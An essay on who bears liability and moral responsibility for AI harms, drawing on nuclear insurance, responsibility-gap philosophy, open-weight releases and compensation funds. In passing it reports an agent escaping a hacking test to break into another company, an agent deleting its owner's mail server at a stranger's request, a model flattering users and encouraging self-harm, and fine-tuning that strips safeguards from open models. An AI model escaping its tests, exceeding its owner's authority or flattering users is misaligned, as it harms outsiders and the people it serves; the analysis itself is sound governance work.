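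The law caps the industry's liability at that amount. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised to consider further action, which could include paying victims from public money. In return for the cap, operators give up many of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

Inspections developed separately. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate each plant. The teams include staff from other plants, so competitors can see how well it is run. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers the operators' own property, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The owner of a badly run plant can therefore face higher premiums before any accident occurs.

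Trout thinks AI developers should have a similar kind of liability for a narrow set of catastrophes that hurt outsiders. It would be strict and capped, and would fall on the developer alone. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, also uses Price-Anderson as a precedent, but would require developers to buy private insurance. An industry pool would pay for recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would back the insurance for extreme ones. Nuclear operators have to help pay for a large accident through their pool, whereas Stetler's plan would leave more of that cost to taxpayers.

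The nuclear scheme has not been fully tested. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the first layer, and operators have never had to contribute to the second. A worse accident could easily exceed the cap. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation alone for the Fukushima disaster would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, which is more than four times what the American scheme could pay.

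AI would also be harder to insure in this way, partly because there are few frontier developers to share the cost. If six companies had to provide the same $16 billion, each would owe almost $2.7 billion, which Google could afford far more easily than a start-up. They might also all need to claim at once, because thousands of customers may run copies of the same flawed AI model, and attackers could use one technique against models from several companies. A fault at one reactor doesn't usually cause accidents at others. Anyone can also copy a model once its weights are public, whereas a reactor stays in one place.

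Rivalry is a more serious problem for peer inspection. Many American nuclear operators sell electricity in separate regions, so they lose little by showing each other how they run a plant. An inspector from OpenAI who read Anthropic's training records might learn how to build a better model, and competition law could restrict what the two companies shared. The mutual could hire its own inspectors instead, but it would lose some of the expertise that makes a mutual attractive.

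Nuclear inspectors also work alongside a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a dangerous reactor to shut down. A plant that ignores its peers' advice risks attracting the regulator's attention. An AI mutual's main threat would be to withdraw cover, but a developer with $131 billion could continue without insurance unless the law required it.

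## Which risks does no one cover?

An AI catastrophe could cost more than the developer and its insurers can pay, so victims could go uncompensated even if everyone agreed who was at fault. Many smaller risks go uncovered for other reasons. One way to find them is to describe a risk precisely and ask who must prevent it, who must watch for it and who must pay if it happens.

The answers can reveal three kinds of gap:

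- *Missing duty*: nobody has to do it. For example, the law often doesn't require anyone to report a near miss.
- *Hollow duty*: someone has to do it but lacks the necessary power, knowledge or money. A firm with $20 billion that owes $200 billion is in this position.
- *Unenforceable duty*: someone could do it, but nobody can make them. A company's voluntary promise to monitor its agents is an example.

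This method needs a specific risk, such as "an agent escapes from a developer's hacking test and breaks into another company." "AI crime" is too vague, because the answers depend on who runs the system and whom it harms. In the Hugging Face case, the answer to all three questions was OpenAI, which had the money, the power and, after May, the knowledge. But no outsider could have made OpenAI monitor those tests, so its duty to do so was largely unenforceable.

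### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual normally gives the operator control by describing what a machine will do. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

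Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in its building makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this. The lift learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do. He told The Irish Times (2023) that this gap was becoming a "responsibility abyss".

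Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If a harm can be traced to a human, that human is responsible. If it can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, then nobody is responsible and it is a mistake to demand that someone be.

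Tigard and Matthias could therefore agree that a particular harm was nobody's fault and still disagree about whether there was a responsibility gap. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) gives an example. Someone struck by lightning usually has nobody to sue, and few people would call that a gap. A self-learning drone that swerves to avoid an airliner and crashes into someone on the ground seems different, because people chose to fly the drone.

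Someone may also be responsible for that choice. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a military commander who can't control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of harm, as Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025). Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. If so, the only harms no one is responsible for are those that nobody could reasonably have foreseen when they decided to build or use the system.

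Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call missing knowledge and control a "red herring", because people also have limited knowledge of and control over their own conduct. Most chatbots' weights also stay fixed after release, unlike the lift's program. Matthias's argument can still apply to these chatbots, but it has to rest on how hard they are to predict.

#### What each side would count as evidence

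Oimann and Tollon think the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they disagree about what responsibility is. For Matthias, it depends on facts about a person, such as what they knew and could control. Applying his view to the Hugging Face break-in would mean examining OpenAI's alerts, logs and decisions. Given the earlier warnings, someone was probably responsible for restarting the tests on 7 July even by this standard. The first escape in May is therefore a better candidate for a responsibility gap.

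Oimann and Tollon place Tigard among the philosophers who think that how people hold one another responsible determines who is responsible. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), Tigard argues that demands for an answer and reactions such as disappointment help to locate responsibility. On this view, the Hugging Face chief executive's demand for the agents' records and OpenAI's published account of its mistakes are evidence of who is responsible. Surveys could also be evidence. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems.

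Such a survey wouldn't persuade Matthias, because people can blame someone who had no control. Oimann and Tollon give the example of a society that starts to hold young children morally responsible. Tigard's side can reply that a reaction also has to be fitting, but then they need to explain what makes a reaction fitting. More incidents are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute on their own.

#### Moral, legal and practical gaps

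Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a harm can involve one without the other. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for a faulty lift even if nobody was to blame. A company can also be at fault for a loss that the law doesn't compensate.

A gap may exist in one branch of law and not another. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because no user, developer or deployer has complete control over it. The victim might still be able to sue for negligence.

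There is a practical gap when a victim has a good claim but can't use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that courts need to know whom an agent was acting for and whether it had authority for each act, and that existing technical protocols don't provide this information quickly enough. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats an agent with no identifiable human owner as the hardest case.

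Danaher thinks some gaps in moral responsibility are welcome. Even if he is right, an injured person still has medical bills, and showing that nobody deserves blame doesn't settle who should pay them.

### A model that anyone can download

Suppose a developer tests a model and publishes its weights. Someone else *fine-tunes* a copy (trains it further on new data) until it stops refusing to help with fraud. A criminal then uses the altered copy to trick a pensioner out of $40,000.

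| Duty | Who might have it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the fraud | The developer before publication; the stranger and the criminal afterwards | The developer loses control of the copies, and the other two have no wish to prevent fraud |
| Watch for it | Websites that host altered models | Any view of copies that people run privately |
| Pay for it | The criminal, the stranger and possibly the developer | A known name, enough money or a clear legal obligation |

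The developer's best chance to prevent the fraud is before publication, because the release can't be reversed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says this irreversibility makes every earlier step more important. But testing whether the published model refuses to help criminals isn't enough. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable theirs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that people can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary, harmless data.

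The developer therefore needs to test what the model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI assessed how well gpt-oss-120b resisted tampering before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about potentially dangerous practical biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

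If every developer in this position justifies publishing by arguing that one more model adds little danger, the models that anyone can download could become much more dangerous without any developer accepting responsibility for the change. This could happen even if the argument is true of each release.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor or recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two releases. Outside evaluators found that one model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but its developer could reverse the release. OpenAI can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but users of the old one would have to choose to switch.

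*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness, since researchers have also used fine-tuning to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI ran on its own computers. This is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe. But a company that runs the model can inspect the training data a customer submits, monitor the resulting model and close the account, and nobody can do these things with a model that has been downloaded.

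The pensioner is also unlikely to get any money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests holding businesses that deploy altered models liable under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. That could help someone injured by an altered chatbot, but the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might include the stranger's altered copy.

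Model cards and licences don't solve the problem either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that model cards, which describe a model, can't divide responsibility between its developer and later users. Common open-source licences such as Apache and MIT don't restrict what people use a model for. A stricter licence would give later users a duty, but the developer couldn't enforce it against someone it couldn't identify.

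Most of the protection therefore has to come from deciding whether and how to publish a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, according to concrete safety criteria, and withholding those that can't be released safely. Publishing weights has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study a model, so a ban on all open models would be too crude. Under a better rule, developers would assume that someone will remove the safeguards and judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open models.

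### Harms with no identifiable victim

Suppose a hiring tool reduces older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. If 100,000 older people apply through it, about 1,000 lose an interview they would otherwise have had. But 91,000 get no interview, and nobody can tell which 1,000 the tool harmed. Each rejected applicant has only about a 1% chance of being one of them, so none could show that the tool was probably the reason they got no interview.

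The employers may not notice either. If 200 employers each receive 500 of these applications, a typical employer interviews 45 older people instead of 50. Chance alone often changes that number by six or seven. But across all 200, the total falls from 10,000 to 9,000, far too large a drop to be chance.

The company that provides the tool should therefore be responsible for monitoring it, because that company can combine results from all its customers. The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, after they sell them. A regulator also needs the power to see the combined results, since a provider that finds discrimination has a commercial reason not to report it.

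Some countries' discrimination laws help by letting groups or public bodies rely on statistics. It is harder to think of a law that covers the other diffuse harm Kasneci and Kasneci describe, in which people trust a fluent AI system too much. Millions of people could become slightly worse at noticing mistakes without anyone owing them compensation. Fines may be the best remedy for harms like these, because their usual drawback, that they don't compensate victims, matters less when nobody can identify the victims.

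### Too many people, or the wrong one

Suppose a developer tests a model that has no access to email. A software company then relies on those tests when it connects the model to email, and a customer relies on the company's safeguards when she lets the model manage her mail server. Each has a reason to trust the others, but nobody has tested the whole system.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The paper argues that agents can produce outcomes for which "no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility".

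This is an example of the *problem of many hands*, a phrase that Custers and colleagues trace to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson about public officials. With so many contributors, an outsider may not be able to tell who was responsible, and each contributor can blame another.

Kiener thinks the difficulty is too much responsibility, not too little. If everyone who contributed to a harm has to answer for it, a victim could have hundreds of people to question. Holding them all answerable isn't practical, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

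Kiener allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. In the email example, this suggests starting with the software company, which decided to combine the model with email and could have tested the combination.

#### The nearest human

The opposite mistake is to blame one person who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such people *moral crumple zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

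Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places with no experienced pathologist. Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic passes on a false diagnosis, and the patient pays for treatment he doesn't need. The clinic bought the system because nobody there, including the nurse, could check the images. She would still be easy to blame because she gave him the result.

A list of duties could hide this problem, because it would look complete with the nurse's name next to "check the diagnosis". Asking whether she knew enough to check it shows that she couldn't carry out that duty. The clinic or the manufacturer should have arranged for a remote expert to review positive results, or at least told patients that no expert had reviewed them.

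### Would the proposed repairs work?

#### Taking answerability

Kiener has argued that people involved in building or using an AI system can make themselves answerable for harm by declaring, before or after it happens, that they are. The declaration works rather like a promise, which creates a new obligation.

Kiener's more recent view avoids the objection that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, because it holds that everyone involved is already answerable. When one of them steps forward, that person gives the victim permission to hold them to account without being arbitrary or unjust.

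This is a good response to the problem of many hands, because the victim gets a particular person to question. But it doesn't provide compensation, and it fails if nobody volunteers. A company could fix the second problem by making it part of someone's job to answer for harm. For example, before each hacking test it could name an executive who would have to answer to any outsider the test harmed. The executive would need access to the logs and the power to stop the test, or the company would have created another moral crumple zone.

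In the pensioner's case, the developer could volunteer to explain why it published the model, but not what the stranger did to the copy. The pensioner would still have lost $40,000.

#### Shared and fiduciary duties

Custers and colleagues deny that development, deployment and use are clearly separable stages. Companies keep updating AI systems after release, often using data from users, so developers, deployers and users all help shape the result. This is a strong objection to giving each company the duties of a single stage, but a weaker one to timing duties relative to a specific act. A company that both develops and deploys a system can still have to take one precaution before a test and another during it.

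Under one proposal, the law would presume everyone involved liable unless they could prove they had no control. Those held liable would pay in proportion to their influence. Anyone who could notice a danger but not fix it would have a duty to warn the others, which would help with handovers like the one in the email example.

Under proportional liability, a victim can lose part of the compensation when one of the liable parties can't pay. If a court held the stranger and the criminal 90% responsible for the pensioner's $40,000 loss and the developer 10%, the pensioner might recover only $4,000. Joint and several liability would let him collect the full amount from the developer, but Custers and colleagues distinguish their proposal from that rule. The presumption could also be hard on the nurse, who might have to pay a share because she had some control. She could have refused to pass on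 the result.

Custers and colleagues would add *fiduciary duties*, the very high standard of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. They think this would help when no one is liable or the nearest human takes the blame, because liability would fall on whoever had taken too little care. That could help the nurse if a court found that the manufacturer or the clinic had neglected the patient's interests. But loyalty is hard to apply when people's interests conflict. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, can't be fully loyal to both the employer and a rejected applicant.

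They acknowledge that their approach won't close every gap and could discourage innovation. The approach might also lead companies to avoid learning how their systems work, so that they could deny having had any control. They cite the EU's draft AI Liability Directive in support of their proposal, but the Commission announced plans to withdraw it a month after their article appeared online.

#### Compensation funds

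Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance. A compensation fund could do the same for harm from AI. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. The United States taxes vaccines to pay for certain vaccine injuries, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

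A fund like the British one would suit the pensioner, since he wouldn't have to find the stranger or the criminal. A levy on AI developers that raised $100 million a year could repay 2,500 people who had each lost $40,000. Deciding who qualified would be difficult. If claimants had to prove that the criminal used an altered AI model, most would probably fail. Without that requirement, the fund would also have to cover ordinary fraud and could quickly run out of money.

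A fund would do little for the older job applicants, because nobody could say which of them to pay. It also wouldn't give victims an explanation unless it had the power to investigate.

A flat levy would give developers no extra reason to be careful, since a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one. The levy could instead be higher for developers that publish more dangerous models, and the fund could try to recover its payments from anyone at fault. But the fund couldn't recall the altered model, so other criminals could still use the same copy.
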